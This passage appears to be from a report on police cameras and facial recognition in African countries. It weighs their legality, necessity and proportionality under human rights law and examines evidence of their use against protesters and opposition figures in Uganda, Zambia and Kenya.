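In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, because the force's policy left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Ed Bridges had brought the case after the force probably scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. The judges also faulted the force's data protection assessment. But they did not find the intrusion disproportionate, given that police had publicised the deployments, looked for specific people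 and deleted unmatched faces almost at once. Facial recognition can therefore be unlawful because the rules governing it are too loose, even where judges consider the intrusion modest.

No African court appears to have ruled on police facial recognition in a public place. The disputes that have reached African judges and regulators concern smaller systems. *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) reports a High Court decision about a private clinic's cameras. The judge set aside the compensation award because the clinic had not had a hearing, but left in place an order about the cameras. The judge also noted that Kenya's data protection act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages. If a patient can have such trouble getting compensation from a clinic, someone wrongly flagged by police cameras is unlikely to find it easier.

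### Legality

A surveillance law must make roughly clear when the authorities may watch people, and it must limit what officials can do. Almost none of the 11 countries has a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update, and this is the report's strongest finding.

Uganda's 2019 data protection act applies to public bodies, so Basimanyane slightly overstates the case in writing that neither the interception act nor any other law regulates the country's Huawei cameras. But the 2019 act has no rules on who may go on a watchlist, how long police may keep facial data, or who must approve a search for a face. Similar gaps troubled the judges in the Glukhin case.

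Nairobi's safe-city camera system came five years before Kenya's national privacy legislation, according to Domino Theory, an online magazine. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 6 of 6)*, published by EPIC, an American privacy group, found that Kenya still had no national policy on installing and using CCTV about two years after the privacy act passed. Kenya appointed a data protection commissioner in 2020, according to part 5 of the same series. By then, the police had been using the cameras for about six years.

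Mauritius is probably in the best position of the 11 countries. It passed its first data protection law in 2004 and a stricter one in 2017, and in 2026 it sought EU recognition that its data protection is adequate, according to Biometric Update's *There's no digital ID without data protection*. EU officials assessing adequacy must also examine how a country's police and security services obtain personal data. Mauritius's 4,143 cameras could therefore face closer outside scrutiny than those in the other ten countries, although EU recognition would not be a ruling that the cameras are lawful.

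A general data protection act can restrict the police if a regulator is willing to apply it. South Africa, which is not among the 11 countries, was seeking suppliers of police body cameras with facial recognition in 2026. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules*, reports that the country's Information Regulator considers this use of facial recognition prohibited by default, so the police would need to find an exception that covers it. In the 11 countries, by contrast, police have generally used whatever capabilities their systems have until someone stops them.

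None of the 11 governments carried out a human rights assessment before installing its surveillance system. An assessment would have described what data the cameras collect, who might be harmed by errors or abuse, and whether a less intrusive system would be enough. Article 17 does not mention assessments, so failing to make one does not automatically violate the treaty. But a government that never compared the alternatives will find it hard to convince a judge that the system it chose is necessary and proportionate.

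Failing to assess a system's effect on data protection can itself break national law. In October 2021 Kenya's High Court quashed the roll-out of the Huduma card, a digital identity card, because the government had not made such an assessment. The judge applied the Data Protection Act of 2019 even though officials had collected much of the data before it came into force. In May 2025 the same court ordered Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises, to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya without an adequate assessment. A legal challenge to Nairobi's cameras could cite both rulings, although the government would invoke the exemption for national security.

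Facial recognition in most of the 11 countries would therefore probably fail the test at this step, regardless of its effect on crime. The case against ordinary cameras is weaker, because they collect less information and courts have tended to accept general police powers as a basis for simple filming. Wakabi's statement that the surveillance is not legal is therefore better supported for facial recognition than for the cameras themselves.

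### Necessity and the evidence on crime

The governments have a serious case for surveillance. Several of the countries have suffered mass-casualty terrorism, including the Westgate attack in Nairobi, and have too few officers to watch a capital of several million people. The Africa-China Reporting Project describes how Huawei and the Kenyan phone company Safaricom set up more than 1,800 cameras in central Nairobi that send live pictures to police headquarters, where officers can see an emergency and send the nearest help. Huawei's Adam Lane said this had enabled the authorities to "maximize public safety" since 2014.

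*What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), by DFRLab, a research unit of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, also attributes the purchases to local security threats and gaps in infrastructure, besides the low price. The African Commission's study adds traffic management and the prevention of crushes at large gatherings, benefits that do not depend on catching anyone. The European Court of Human Rights accepted as "beyond dispute" that European societies rely heavily on modern methods of identification against organised crime and terrorism, and African governments can reasonably say the same of theirs.

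Some benefits are also hard to measure. A country may have one major attack in 10 years, so a system that prevented the next one would not show up in annual crime statistics. After a bombing, police can use footage to reconstruct the attacker's route, which may lead them to his accomplices even though it didn't prevent the attack. Governments also argue, as TechCentral puts it, that they must occasionally violate one citizen's privacy to prevent a much greater crime. That argument is persuasive for a search aimed at a suspect but much weaker as a reason to record everybody.

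Huawei said that crime fell by 46 per cent from 2014 to 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its system covered. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of CSIS pointed out in 2019 that Kenyan police statistics showed smaller reductions for Nairobi and Mombasa, and that by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi had risen above its level before the cameras. Neither comparison shows how the cameras affected crime, because extra patrols may have caused the fall in 2015, and the later rise in reported crime could mean that more victims were going to the police.

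A fair test compares the change in a district with cameras to the change in a similar district without them. Suppose recorded crimes fall from 1,000 to 800 where police install cameras, and from 1,000 to 900 in the comparison district. The simple before-and-after figure is a fall of 20 per cent. The estimated effect of the cameras is smaller:

1 − (800/1,000) ÷ (900/1,000) = 0.11, or about 11 per cent

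Researchers have run many tests of whether surveillance cameras reduce crime, mostly in Britain and the United States. Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas combined 76 of these tests in a 2019 review and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. It fell most in car parks, by about 37 per cent, and the effect was stronger where staff actively watched the screens. The review found no significant effect on violent crime, which governments most often cite when they buy these systems.

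The review's findings may not apply to Africa. It mainly covers conventional cameras, and facial recognition might reduce crime more by identifying people an operator would not know. African police may also respond more slowly to what the cameras show, which would reduce the benefit. Car thefts and break-ins will probably fall where the cameras work and somebody watches them, with no visible change in murders. Huawei's figure of 46 per cent is more than three times the review's average, and without a comparison district there is little reason to believe that the cameras caused the fall in crime.

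IDS's researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. CMS adds that, according to court records, few prosecutions had relied on surveillance footage. Those records may understate how much the footage helped, because police can use a recording to find a suspect and then rely on a witness or a confession in court, and many African court files are not searchable. Even so, governments that have committed hundreds of millions of dollars to these systems should be able to point to a good number of convictions.

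Almost nobody has evaluated these systems properly, so their benefit is unproven but not disproved. In his interview with CIVICUS, Wakabi answered "No" to the question of whether the systems are achieving their purpose, but his evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody knows.

The law requires the state to justify an interference with privacy, so a lack of evidence that the cameras work counts against it. If officials cannot show a benefit after five to 10 years of operation, a judge may decide that they have not shown that the surveillance is necessary, even though the cameras' effect remains statistically uncertain. Officials could still gather this evidence by publishing crime figures for districts with and without cameras, or by adding cameras to a few districts at a time in random order and comparing the results.

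The threat also has to be real in the country concerned. IDS stated in its announcement that Zambia and Senegal have no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges, which is implausible, at least about crime. Every country of many millions has murders and armed robberies, and in 2025 jihadists attacked a Malian town on Senegal's border. Wakabi said more carefully in the CIVICUS interview that the terrorism threat in these countries is "relatively low". A relatively low threat is reason to ask why Senegal needed cameras that reportedly cost $167 million, but it doesn't prove that Senegal had no legitimate reason for them.

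Whether surveillance is necessary also depends on the alternatives. In New York, researchers randomly assigned extra street lighting to some public housing estates, and serious outdoor crime at night fell by about 36 per cent. The result may not transfer to Lusaka or Dakar, but a government that wants fewer robberies should at least have compared cameras with lighting, which records nobody. Cameras can also be used less intrusively. Traffic police can count vehicles without storing number plates, and operators can watch for fires and fights without identifying faces.

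### Proportionality

An interference with privacy may help to prevent crime and still be too great for what it achieves. Roberts made this objection in IDS's announcement. He said that surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified, but not filming all citizens, who are "suspected of no crime". The High Commissioner's report similarly describes facial recognition at an assembly as an interference on a "mass and indiscriminate scale".

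To illustrate that scale with a hypothetical example, suppose 2,000 cameras each register 5,000 faces a day and the operator keeps the results for 30 days. The database then holds 300 million records, each showing a face, a place and a time. If police are looking for 500 people, and each passes a camera 10 times a day, those people account for 150,000 of the records, or one in 2,000. The other 99.95 per cent show the movements of people the police were not looking for.

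If the system immediately deleted every unmatched face, it would keep only the 150,000 matches and any false alerts, rather than 300 million faces. Cameras would still check everyone who passed, but the police could no longer look up where a teacher or a trade unionist had been three weeks before. The loss of privacy therefore depends heavily on settings that outsiders cannot see.

The report's sweeping conclusion is most open to challenge on proportionality. The judges in the Bridges case tolerated limited scanning with quick deletion, so not every facial recognition camera is disproportionate. The 11 governments could argue that their systems resemble the Welsh one, but they would have to publish their rules on retention and watchlists, and most appear to have none. Preventing car theft cannot justify letting the police keep every face indefinitely and search them for any reason.

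The High Commissioner recommends a stricter standard for protests, under which authorities should generally not record assemblies unless there are concrete signs of serious crime, such as violence or the use of firearms. They should use existing recordings only to identify people suspected of serious crimes, and delete the rest immediately. For example, police could search footage of a march for a man who had fired a gun, but not to identify the people marching beside him.

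### The report's recommendations and Jili's objection

Most of the report's recommendations answer a particular failure under the three-part test. The table combines those that Biometric Update and CIVICUS list.

| Problem | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| No law limits public cameras or facial recognition | A specific law that defines permitted uses and requires a judge's approval for certain kinds of monitoring |
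| Governments bought systems without examining the risks | An independent human rights assessment before any new system |
| Nobody outside the security services checks how officers use the systems | An independent oversight body, with scrutiny by courts and parliament |
| Suppliers may keep data or move it abroad | Limits on how long suppliers retain data, and contracts that restrict transfers across borders |
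| The public learns little about the contracts | Transparent procurement |
| People harmed by errors or abuse have nowhere to turn | Accessible ways to complain and obtain redress |

The African Commission's study proposes similar assessments. It also recommends a model law on AI, which governments could adapt, and eventually a binding African convention on AI and human rights. It recommends this gradual approach because the technology changes quickly. The disadvantage of the approach is that treaties are slow. The Malabo Convention, for example, took nine years to come into force.

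The IDS proposals are in tension with Roberts's suggestion that filming everyone is disproportionate in itself. If it is, a law that lets the filming continue under supervision would regulate the violation without ending it. The recommendations make more sense if the objection is to unlimited storage and searching, which a law can restrict. Anyone who thinks the filming itself is disproportionate should, like da Hora, call for governments to abandon facial recognition.

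Jili objects to the remedy for a different reason. As CMS summarises his position, new laws could themselves be dangerous, because governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation that criminalises ordinary citizens. He sees balancing security and liberty as the harder problem once the technology has become part of a society's institutions. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* reports that 16 African governments had already adopted Huawei's surveillance technology in their everyday operations.

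IDS's own earlier research gives him some support. *Surveillance Law in Africa* (Roberts, 2021), a review of six countries, four of which are also in the 2026 study, found that governments were passing laws that expanded their surveillance powers while the constitutions still guaranteed privacy. This can lead to cases like Russia's, where a government decree authorized Moscow's metro cameras when police went looking for Glukhin. A parliament controlled by the ruling party could respond to the IDS report by passing a "Public Cameras Act" that permits everything the police already do, and officials could then say the surveillance is legal.

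The evidence from South Africa supports both sides. BusinessLive's *State surveillance a growing threat in Africa, warns digital rights group* (2021) reports ADRN's view that strong privacy laws there did not stop the state from abusing its powers, but that an active civil society, independent media and reputable courts helped to rein it in. In February 2021, in a victory for privacy, the Constitutional Court ruled that the state's bulk interception of communications was unlawful because no statute authorised it. Parliament later passed an act that authorises bulk interception with a judge's approval. This is close to the outcome Jili fears, although the need for a judge's approval is a new safeguard.

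The best reply to Jili is that police in Kampala and Nairobi already use the cameras and did not wait for a law to do so. Refusing to legislate therefore leaves their powers as wide as they are now. A law that restricts surveillance, rather than merely authorising it, would make illegal something that police do today. If a bill bars searches for peaceful protesters, orders the deletion of unmatched faces and lets victims sue, it gives lawyers something to use in court. Jili may not disagree, since he complained in his work for EPIC that governments rarely accompany surveillance technology with robust regulation.

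The reply is weaker where courts are not independent. The 2021 review found that illegal surveillance went unpunished and that civil society lacked the capacity to hold the state to account, and a new law would not change either. In such a country, campaigners may do better to press the government not to buy more cameras or face-matching software, because outsiders can check whether it has signed another contract much more easily than whether an officer has searched for a protester's face.

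## Uganda and Zambia: cameras, interception and the opposition

In August 2019 Joe Parkinson, Nicholas Bariyo and Josh Chin of The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped security agencies in Uganda and Zambia spy on government opponents. The main allegations concerned the interception of private messages, which needs different tools from camera surveillance, but writers on African smart cities still cite the investigation as proof that Chinese cameras are used to suppress dissent. The best evidence that either government used cameras against protesters came from the Ugandan police, 15 months after the report.

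### What The Wall Street Journal reported

The Ugandan target was Robert Kyagulanyi, a musician and opposition politician better known as Bobi Wine. According to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019), the newspaper reported that Huawei engineers helped the authorities hack his WhatsApp and Skype accounts. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages, tapping the network would not have been enough to read them. A summary in the Zimbabwean newspaper The Chronicle, *Huawei technicians help governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*, says the technicians used an Israeli company's spyware to break into Wine's WhatsApp group. Spyware on one member's phone can expose what everyone in such a group writes.

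The operation reportedly had immediate consequences. BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019) reports that police swarmed a concert where the opposition had planned a surprise. The Chronicle says the hacking led to the arrest of Wine and dozens of his supporters.

In Zambia, Huawei technicians allegedly helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site. Police then tracked the bloggers down and arrested them.

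The allegations came from security officials who worked directly with the Huawei employees, according to ITPro's *Huawei employees allegedly aid cyber espionage in Africa*. NDTV cites a senior officer in Uganda's surveillance unit. These officials would know whether foreign technicians had helped them, and they had little obvious reason to falsely implicate themselves in an illegal operation. But they spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot judge their motives or question them further.

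Zambia's ruling party, the Patriotic Front, had already written on its Facebook page in April 2019 that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" four anti-government bloggers, whom the police had arrested. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) cites this post as public evidence. It also notes that the investigation found no evidence of spying on behalf of Beijing.

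Huawei and both governments denied the report within days. In a letter to the newspaper, quoted in Klein's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*, the company's lawyer Steven Friedman called the article "neither a fair nor a responsible representation" of its legitimate business. A spokesperson for Uganda's president called the accusations "totally false", and a Zambian government spokesperson called the newspaper "malicious", according to OODA Loop. The Zambian denial is hard to reconcile with the Facebook post. The ruling party may have exaggerated Huawei's role to frighten other bloggers, but in that case the party spread the story before the newspaper did.

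On the scale of evidence set out earlier, the Ugandan allegation is in the second grade because it comes from a published investigation, but near the bottom of that grade because the sources are anonymous. A forensic examination of one of the hacked phones would have made it much stronger. The Zambian case is better supported because the party's boast comes close to an official admission. However, the party did not say in its post how police tracked the bloggers, so the claim about which tool they used still depends on the newspaper's sources.

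Neither case is evidence about facial recognition, and the closest connection to cameras is a trip that Ugandan security officials made to Algiers in 2017, at Huawei's invitation, to study the city's new video surveillance system. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, repeats one official's account of the visit: "We discussed hacking individuals in the opposition who can threaten national security". If he was right, a visit to study cameras also included discussion of breaking into phones, which suggests that a vendor relationship built on cameras can give a government access to other kinds of help.

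Later accounts blur the difference between interception and camera surveillance. CMS's summary of the 2026 IDS report on smart-city surveillance uses the interception story as its example for Uganda. Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan digital rights group, says in a report described by Kisakye that Huawei-assisted hacking in 2018 led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 elections. The messages officers read in 2018 could have helped them map Wine's network, but police had other ways, including the cameras, to find the hundreds of people they arrested more than two years later.

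### Kampala's cameras

Uganda's police bought their camera system from Huawei for $126 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. IDS gives a figure of $189 million, perhaps because it includes later phases. Police said in 2019 that the cameras would reduce rising violent crime. An election was due in early 2021, and Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change, then the largest opposition party, told reporters that the project was "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us".

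By late 2020 the system had 83 monitoring centres, 522 operators (about six per centre) and 50 commanders, according to figures from President Yoweri Museveni in a press report in the AI Incident Database. If the operators worked in three shifts, about 174 were on duty at any time. With the 5,000 cameras that IDS later counted, each would have had nearly 30 to watch. The network may have been smaller in 2020, but even 15 live pictures are too many for one person to follow closely. Unless software alerted them, officers would have learned more from searching recordings after an event than from watching live, and the November protests gave them a reason to search.

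### The protests of November 2020

Security forces arrested Wine, a presidential candidate, on 18 November 2020 in Luuka, eastern Uganda, as he prepared to hold a rally two months before the election. Police said he had broken Covid-19 rules by gathering large crowds. Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda's Lethal Clampdown* (2021) calls this a pretext. Protests broke out in Kampala and other towns, and the authorities responded with tear gas and live bullets. Two days later, police had counted 16 dead and 45 injured, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2020). The organisation later put the number killed at 54.

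The authorities announced almost at once that they would use cameras to find suspects. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020), published on 19 November, reported that police were going through footage for people who had burned tyres in the road, looted shops or undressed women wearing yellow, the colour of Museveni's party. Some protesters in custody were also helping to identify their accomplices, and security agencies had sent people, some of them undercover, to find the ringleaders.

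Police then described their methods publicly. New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters* quotes their spokesman, Fred Enanga, who said commanders had stepped up efforts to identify "protesters and looters" and detectives were using public and private CCTV, "licence plate readers and facial recognition". Police put out the same message on Twitter, according to New Vision's *Police steps up operations over riots, looting*.

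The Ugandan police said that they were using facial recognition to identify people who had taken part in protests. This is an official admission, the strongest grade of evidence. A Ugandan claimant could begin with the spokesman's statement, whereas Nikolay Glukhin had to persuade the European Court of Human Rights that Moscow's police had probably used facial recognition to identify him.

Sources disagree on how many of the suspects police found using the cameras. Police said in New Vision that they had arrested 836 people in connection with the violence. They had charged 362 of them, and 330 were on remand. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses*, relying on a report by Quartz Africa, says police confirmed that they had used images from the system to track down "more than 836 persons". The press report in the AI Incident Database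 says that the cameras helped to find only "some of" the suspects. This smaller claim fits the New Vision figure, which counts everyone arrested over the riots, whether or not the cameras helped to find them.

The Independent's *Forty captured on CCTV cameras arrested for attacks on police officers* gives the only separate count of arrests traced to cameras. It reports that security teams reviewed footage and arrested 40 people suspected of attacking officers, some by throwing stones. Those 40 are just under 5 per cent of the 836 arrests. The true share could be higher, because the 40 were suspected of one kind of offence and officers may also have used footage to find looters, but there is no evidence that cameras led to all 836 arrests.

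The best documented of these arrests was also the easiest to justify. Footage from central Kampala showed four men attacking the officer in charge of Nakivubo police post, one of them with a hammer. Police arrested a man they accused of using the hammer, and an official inquiry also covered the attack, according to Daily Monitor's *Govt probe report on November riots leaks*. Few people would object to detectives searching recordings for the attacker, and even the UN High Commissioner's strict standard for protests would probably allow it.

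The arrest does not show that facial recognition worked, though. An officer could have spotted the man by his clothes (The Independent describes what he wore), shown a still to people in the area, or had his name from someone already in custody. A complete account linking Uganda's system to an arrest would identify the picture police used, the collection of faces they searched, the candidates the software returned and the person who chose among them. ECNL's *Case Study* (2023) is right to state that Ugandan police used facial recognition to track protesters in November 2020, but without such an account nobody can say how many they found with it, or how many of those were the wrong people.

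The police also had reasons to exaggerate. They had spent $126 million on cameras and wanted them to look useful, and a public warning that software could pick faces out of a crowd might keep people at home before an election. Enanga's reference to private CCTV also means some of the footage came from shops and offices rather than the Huawei network.

He said police were identifying "protesters and looters", and the force wrote on Twitter of "violent political and criminal protests". Looting is a crime everywhere, but protesting against a candidate's arrest is not. In the Glukhin case, the European Court of Human Rights condemned the use of facial recognition to search for people because they had protested. The Ugandan police may have meant only violent protesters, but their statement did not say so, and Ugandan law had no rules on facial searches that required them to make the distinction.

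Six weeks later, on 30 December, police made a second group of arrests, detaining 90 people in Kalangala, an island district in Lake Victoria. They accused them of belonging to violent mobile teams from Kampala. According to The Ug Post's *Police finishes interviewing Kalangala NUP suspects*, the investigators included CCTV analysts, and police said surveillance video and intelligence had implicated the suspects. NUP is the National Unity Platform, Wine's party. The allegations included incitement to violence, careless use of the roads and acts likely to spread disease, most of them much less serious than attacking an officer with a hammer.

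This evidence also comes from the police, but it is weaker evidence of the cameras' role. The suspects were in Kalangala while Wine was campaigning there, so officers needed no software to find them. Video from Kampala could have linked some of them to earlier violence, as police implied, but it could equally have been used to justify the arrest of a campaign team afterwards. Matching the recordings to named defendants in court would settle which explanation is right.

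Wakabi told CIVICUS that Uganda's authorities use the system to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters "even after protests have ended". The police statements of November 2020 support his point about use after protests, but they don't establish that police continuously monitor opposition leaders. Showing that would require a watchlist or an account from someone who had worked in one of the 83 centres. Government critics in Uganda have described their own experience in interviews, which are better evidence of how they responded to the cameras than of how police used them.

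### Tracking vehicles, and the election of January 2026

Uganda has also set out to track cars without cameras. In July 2021 the government signed an agreement with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, for digital number plates that contain a tracking device. ECNL cites press coverage from that month of "compulsory GPS tracking of vehicles". The government could point to an attack in June, when gunmen on motorcycles fired on the car of the works minister, General Katumba Wamala, wounding him and killing his daughter and driver. Officials began fitting the new plates to government vehicles in late 2023.

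Number plates with trackers could reveal more about where a vehicle has been than cameras that read ordinary plates, because a driver can avoid the cameras, but a working tracker also reports from side streets and villages. If officials kept the location records, they could look up which vehicles had stopped near a party meeting. The trackers would also make stolen cars easier to find.

Kisakye reports that Unwanted Witness counts digital number plates among the tools it believes governments really use to monitor and control their populations. The group may be right about official motives, but it is inferring them from what the technology can do. Evidence of such use would be a location record in an activist's case file, or testimony from an official with access to the tracking data.

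Concern grew before the January 2026 general election. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance*, from August 2025, describes fears especially for journalists and human rights defenders. It mentions the Huawei cameras and compulsory biometric SIM registration, which could help police link a face in a crowd to a phone number.

Two days before the vote on 15 January, Uganda's communications regulator ordered operators to suspend public access to the internet. The shutdown is the best documented digital measure of that election, and it did not involve cameras. It may have deprived the security services of information, since people who cannot post leave fewer public traces. Police cameras could have kept working because they usually send their pictures over a dedicated network.

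Wakabi told CIVICUS three months after the January 2026 vote that Uganda used facial recognition against dissent, repeating his earlier claim, but he named no one police had identified this way during the campaign. His statement is an expert's general judgement, which is weaker evidence than the police's own announcements in 2020. Police may have learned to say less about their methods.

### Zambia's two Chinese projects

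Accounts of surveillance in Zambia often conflate the country's two large digital projects with Chinese suppliers. Most of the country's street cameras belong to the safe-city project that ZTE built. Huawei's Smart Zambia was mainly a programme of data centres and online government services, though it included plans for surveillance.

| | Safe city | Smart Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | ZTE | Huawei |
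| Main contents | Street cameras, command centre, police radio, communication towers | Data centre, training centre, broadband, online government services |
| Reported cost | $210 million | Over $65 million for the first phase, $333 million for the second |
| After the 2021 change of government | Completed in 2022 | Government cancelled the undisbursed part of the second phase in 2022 |

Zambia's government first awarded the safe city project to ZTE in 2013, without an open tender. The project was nearly ready when Hakainde Hichilema's United Party for National Development (UPND) defeated President Edgar Lungu's Patriotic Front in August 2021. The UPND had condemned the project in opposition but finished it after taking office. According to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022), the new government said it went ahead because 98 per cent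 of the work was complete. The home affairs minister, Jack Mwiimbu, said that the price was too high and that his government would never have considered the project had it been in power at the time.

His reasoning is understandable on financial grounds alone, since stopping at 98 per cent would have saved little and left the debt, but it answers the UPND's earlier criticism less convincingly. A government that believed the cameras threatened its citizens could have finished the police radio network and left facial recognition switched off, or at least published rules for its use.

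The system's stated purposes were to reduce crime, manage traffic and help the police. Wakabi has questioned whether the security case was strong enough, since Zambia faces little terrorism, but traffic management can be justified without a terrorist threat. According to ITWeb Africa, the traffic system links driving licence details to bank accounts so that the authorities can deduct fines automatically. If it works as described, they can take a driver's money without a police officer or a judge making a decision. This makes fines easier to collect, but linking the records also raises the question of who else can search them.

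In Li's *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (2026), based on interviews in Lusaka between 2017 and 2023, officials describe the Huawei project as one that the president wanted and that they could not question. Some believed that Huawei's prices were inflated, and mentioned an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users, or about $200 each. The procurement authority gave its approval only after the government had signed the contract.

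Even so, the surveillance part of Smart Zambia had stalled by 2019 or 2020 and never spread beyond limited pilot zones. Li found that officials' reservations under Lungu were mostly about cost, debt and weak procurement, not the technology. Zambia defaulted on its debt in 2020. After the change of government, officials advised that expanding smart-city surveillance in Lusaka would be politically risky and financially doubtful. A shortage of money limited the project more than any concern for privacy did, which suggests that a richer government or a more generous lender could revive it.

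These dates also make it unlikely that police used cameras to find the four bloggers, even without considering what The Wall Street Journal's sources said about phones and Facebook pages. Police arrested the men in or before April 2019, when ZTE's network was still more than three years from completion and Huawei's covered pilot areas at most.

### Older methods in Zambia

Zambia's political history may explain its surveillance spending if terrorism doesn't. In a chapter of Roberts and Mare's *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (2025), Sam Phiri and Kiss Abraham trace state spying from the colonial police's Special Branch through every government since independence in 1964. A former aide to Kenneth Kaunda, the first president, wrote that an American installed equipment in 1969 that let the state bug every telephone line in the country, and that the government had thousands of informers. Phiri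 and Abraham conclude that the methods changed with each government but the aim was always to keep the ruling elite in power.

Their argument makes political use of the cameras more plausible, since officials who have always watched the opposition will probably try to do it with new equipment. But any particular arrest could also have another explanation, because a state that has long tapped phones and paid informers can find critics without facial recognition.

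Most of the accounts that Phiri and Abraham collected from critics involve these other methods. Thomas Zg'ambo, who runs an investigative website, took an international phone company to court, accusing it of helping the state intercept his calls. He told the researchers he was certain that someone had tried to monitor his communications. Fred M'membe, an opposition leader, complained in 2022 that officers were following him and said he had confronted them in person. Wilson Pondamali, a journalist whom police detained under an earlier government, was less sure that surveillance had led to his detention. "We don't have facts that they were following us," he said of his work online.

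Pondamali's uncertainty makes him more credible, because a witness who wanted to build a case would have claimed more. All three statements are testimony from people affected, the third grade of evidence, and none of the three men attributes his trouble to a street camera. M'membe's statement is the strongest on method, since he says he spoke to the men who followed him.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified what appeared to be a single system in Zambia made by Circles, an Israeli firm whose products exploit weaknesses in telephone networks to reveal calls, texts and locations. Citizen Lab could not tell which agency operated the system. Phiri and Abraham report that Zambia's Financial Intelligence Centre bought $10 million of surveillance technology from another Israeli company, Cyberbit, in 2017. When a member of parliament asked in 2021 whether the centre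 was tapping citizens' phones and WhatsApp calls, the technology minister replied that the government knew of no such tapping. These systems are capable of the surveillance the journalists suspect, but owning them does not show who the targets are.

### The 2025 cyber laws and the election of August 2026

In Zambia, Lungu's government passed a cyber law in 2021, a few months before it lost power, and civil society organisations challenged it in court as a threat to privacy and free expression. In April 2025 Hichilema signed two acts to replace it, the Cyber Security Act and the Cyber Crimes Act. The US embassy in Lusaka warned American citizens that the new legislation provided for intercepting all electronic communications in the country. Zambia's government replied that the law did not allow mass surveillance and that officials would need a warrant to intercept anything.

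Both descriptions could be partly right. A law can require companies to build the means to intercept everyone's messages and still require officials to get a judge's permission before reading any of them. The protection then depends on how readily judges sign warrants and whether anyone checks for interception without one. The acts deal with communications and computer systems, so they change little for the cameras. An officer searching footage for a face is not intercepting a message, so he would not need an interception warrant.

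In August 2026 Zambia held its first general election since ZTE completed the camera network, which the government had once condemned. The completed network shows only that the government could monitor the opposition during the campaign. Showing that it used the cameras against any critic would require an admission, a watchlist or a court file.

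## Kenya: the tracking of protesters since 2024

Kenyan police had been watching central Nairobi through Huawei cameras for a decade when one of the country's largest protest movements began there in June 2024. Over the following year, security forces killed protesters, and dozens of activists disappeared. There is strong evidence that state agents abducted some of them and that police have obtained phone data without a court order, but much weaker evidence that cameras helped the authorities find anyone.

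### A camera system built by a phone company

Coda Story describes Nairobi's network as Huawei's first "Safe City" project in Africa, under a joint contract with Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company. Amnesty International questioned Safaricom for *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (2025), a study of how the Kenyan state used technology against young activists. Safaricom replied that the government had hired it in 2014 for five years to "design, build, and transfer" a national surveillance system, starting in Nairobi and Mombasa. The word "transfer" suggests that the state, not Safaricom, now controls the cameras.

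Amnesty writes that facial recognition cameras densely cover Nairobi's central business district, where all the city's major protests take place. In the passage that Amnesty quotes, Safaricom mentions CCTV and live footage but not facial recognition. Police could still later run facial recognition on footage from ordinary cameras.

Safaricom built the camera system. It also has close to two-thirds of Kenya's mobile subscriptions and holds those customers' call records. When activists told Amnesty that Safaricom had helped the state track them, they meant through their phones, not the cameras.

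### The protests and the disappearances

The protests began over a Finance Bill that would have raised taxes on necessities such as food, transport and banking. Young people organised on TikTok and X without formal leaders, and the movement spread to 44 of Kenya's 47 counties. On 25 June 2024 parliament passed the bill and protesters entered the building. Police fired live and rubber bullets, and President William Ruto called the protests "treasonous".

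Thousands marched again in June and July 2025. Their anger had grown after Albert Ojwang, a 31-year-old blogger, died in police custody that June. Police had linked him to a post about a senior officer, arrested him and driven him 350 km to Nairobi. They said he had killed himself, but pathologists found head injuries and neck compression, and ruled out self-harm.

Amnesty International estimates that excessive force by security agencies led to at least 3,000 arbitrary arrests, 83 enforced disappearances and 128 deaths between June 2024 and July 2025. The dates come from *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests*, Amnesty's announcement of the study. In an enforced disappearance, state agents or people acting with their approval detain someone and conceal what has happened to them.

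The figure for disappearances probably covers only part of that time. Amnesty had already estimated 83 abductions, 63 deaths and 2,000 arrests for 2024 alone. The 2024 abduction figure is well supported, since Kenya's national human rights commission counted 82 cases between June and December that year. The later total adds 65 deaths, the same number that Kenya's police oversight authority counted at protests in June and July 2025, but no disappearances. Yet Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Kenya* (2026) states that plain-clothes forces reportedly abducted suspected protest organisers and social media activists in 2025. Amnesty's announcement gives the figure as "over 83", which is safer.

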